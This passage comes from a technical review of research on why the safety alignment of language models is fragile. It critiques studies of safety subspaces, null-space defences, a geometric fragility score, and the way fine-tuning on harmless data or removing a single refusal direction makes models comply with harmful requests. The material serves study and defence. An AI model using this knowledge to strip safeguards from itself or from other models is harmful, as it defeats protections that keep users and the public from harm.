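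The proof doesn't fully establish the quartic law. The quadratic formula for the alignment loss has an error term of order t³, which can be larger than the law's t⁴ term when t is small. A gradient that is only nearly orthogonal also causes some damage of order t² from the first step. The law is best treated as a plausible description of an intermediate stage of training.

Springer and colleagues also say that the account exposes a blind spot in null-space defences, but that depends on the defence. In the example, checking only the first step would miss the danger, but removing the y component of *every* step would keep y at zero however the loss curves. Such a rule fails only if the sensitive directions themselves move as the weights change. Springer and colleagues allow for this and argue that a projection must keep tracking those directions. GuardSpace's guarantee for its sampled prompts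 doesn't rely on sensitive weight directions, so curvature alone can't break it.

### The rank of sensitivity is not the rank of the update

Low-rank sensitivity and low-rank alignment are different properties because the two ranks describe different matrices. For a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, the update has a rank of at most 4,096. The Fisher matrix, which measures sensitivity, has a row and a column for each of the weight matrix's roughly 16.8 million entries, so its rank can be as high as 16.8 million. Each of its eigenvectors can be reshaped into a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix.

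As with intrinsic dimension, a single direction in weight space can be a full-rank change to a weight matrix. F can therefore have rank 1 even if its one sensitive direction is a full-rank update. A rank-one update can also have no component along any sensitive direction.

Springer and colleagues prove one connection with low-rank activations. If the training errors at a layer's output stay within r dimensions, the rank of F is at most r times the layer's width. For r = 1 and a width of 4,096, the limit is 4,096, which is a tiny fraction of 16.8 million but still allows thousands of sensitive directions.

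To check the first condition, Springer and colleagues computed gradients on 100 safe answers, compressed each matrix's gradient to 4,096 numbers by random projection, and plotted the largest eigenvalues of F. The eigenvalues fall off sharply, but this is partly due to the sample size. With one gradient per answer, F can't have more than 100 nonzero eigenvalues, even if the true sensitivity is spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions. Gradients with no structure would give 100 eigenvalues within a factor of about two of one another, followed by zeros. Only a steep fall within the first 100 is evidence of low-rank sensitivity, and they give no noise baseline for it.

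They also computed an overlap score by putting the actual fine-tuning update into the quadratic form above. After full fine-tuning, datasets of bad medical and financial advice had scores similar to openly harmful data, and harmless datasets scored lower. A deliberately chosen subset of Alpaca was an exception because it damaged safety without scoring clearly higher. For LoRA, the score didn't clearly track harmfulness.

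The score grows with the square of the update's size, so a dataset will score higher just by moving the weights further. Computing it also requires the finished update, which limits its use as a forecast. The third condition, which distinguishes this theory from simpler ones, was not measured because that would have taken too many resources.

### Can geometry predict fragility before fine-tuning?

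Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SKIN-DEEP*, try to rate a model's fragility before anyone fine-tunes it. They run 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless instructions through the aligned model and its base model. At each layer ℓ they look for the direction v that maximises

$$v^{\top}(\Sigma_{\text{aligned}} - 100\,\Sigma_{\text{base}})\,v$$

where each Σ is a covariance matrix of activations. This favours directions along which the aligned model's activations vary a lot and the base model's hardly at all. The Geometric Fragility Score then adds up the layers:

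$$\text{GFS} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\ell}{L}\,|d_\ell|\,\big(1 - |\cos(v_\ell, r_\ell)|\big)$$

Here L is the number of layers and r is the refusal direction. The separation d is the difference between the average harmful and harmless activation along v, divided by their standard deviation. Later layers count for more. A high score is meant to indicate fragility. It requires that v separate harmful from harmless prompts but differ from r.

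The separation is real. Lee and colleagues fitted directions on half of the prompts and tested them on the other half, where the separation was 2.7 to 3.2 standard deviations in their four main models. The cosine term is more vulnerable to sampling error. With 1,000 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, the base model's activations don't vary at all in the sample along more than 3,000 directions. The factor of 100 strongly favors those directions, even if the base model would vary along them on other prompts. An error in v usually lowers its cosine with the refusal direction, so noise can make a model look more fragile.

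There is little evidence that the score predicts anything. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned seven models with rank-8 LoRA on up to 200 harmless Alpaca examples and measured how often they complied with 50 harmful requests. Of the five models that were safe to begin with, four complied with every request after training on 200 examples. The fifth, Gemma-2-9B, had the lowest score of the five and complied with 68% on average over three runs.

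Even if the score were unrelated to the outcome, there would be a one-in-five chance of it matching the one survivor among the five models. Gemma also reached full compliance at some smaller training sizes, so even its advantage depends on the training size. Fine-tuning the three other models in the ranking that scored lower than Gemma would have been an obvious further test. Lee and colleagues describe the result as an association, not a calibrated forecast.

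In Nakamura's experiments, Gemma was the model that stopped refusing after a single direction was removed, so it is hard to call it robust in general. The score may measure resistance to fine-tuning, but it evidently doesn't measure resistance to direction removal.

### How the studies chose their directions

Each of these methods requires choosing which directions count as safety directions, and the studies differ in what they compare that choice with.

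| Study | Directions used | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Perin and colleagues | The 3 to 6 strongest per matrix, chosen by behaviour | More directions, or the whole update |
| Ponkshe and colleagues | The strongest 1% to 99% | Random directions, at every size |
| Zhang and colleagues | Input directions that harmful prompts don't use | No projection, or other sets of prompts |
| Zhou and colleagues | Enough to retain a set share of an entropy | Adding the whole safety vector |
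| Springer and colleagues | Leading eigenvectors of F | None |
| Lee and colleagues | One per layer | A random direction, in removal tests |

Perin and colleagues don't report a noise baseline for LoX. Such a baseline would strengthen six random directions per matrix by the same total amount, then repeat the later fine-tuning. If harmful answers became just as rare as with LoX, the particular directions wouldn't matter. That seems unlikely, given how badly random updates damage models.

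A matched control would help show whether the part of the update that LoX protects is specifically about safety. In Altaf's DPO experiment, the strongest directions of a real run overlapped about as much with those of the half-swapped control as with those of a second real run. The strongest directions of Perin and colleagues' DPO update could therefore also come largely from DPO training in general. Their truncation test shows that six directions are enough to suppress harmful answers, but it doesn't show whether a control update's top six would do the same. Without the control, LoX is evidence only that strengthening an alignment update can protect it.

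Ponkshe and colleagues' random controls rule out the possibility that any k directions would do, since the top ones affected behaviour more. The controls don't include the top directions of an update without alignment content, such as a fine-tune on Wikipedia. If those directions amplified harmful and useful learning as much as the alignment update's top directions did, that would directly confirm that the "safety subspace" is a general learning subspace. If they amplified harmful learning less, the uneven results in the three larger models would be worth re-examining.
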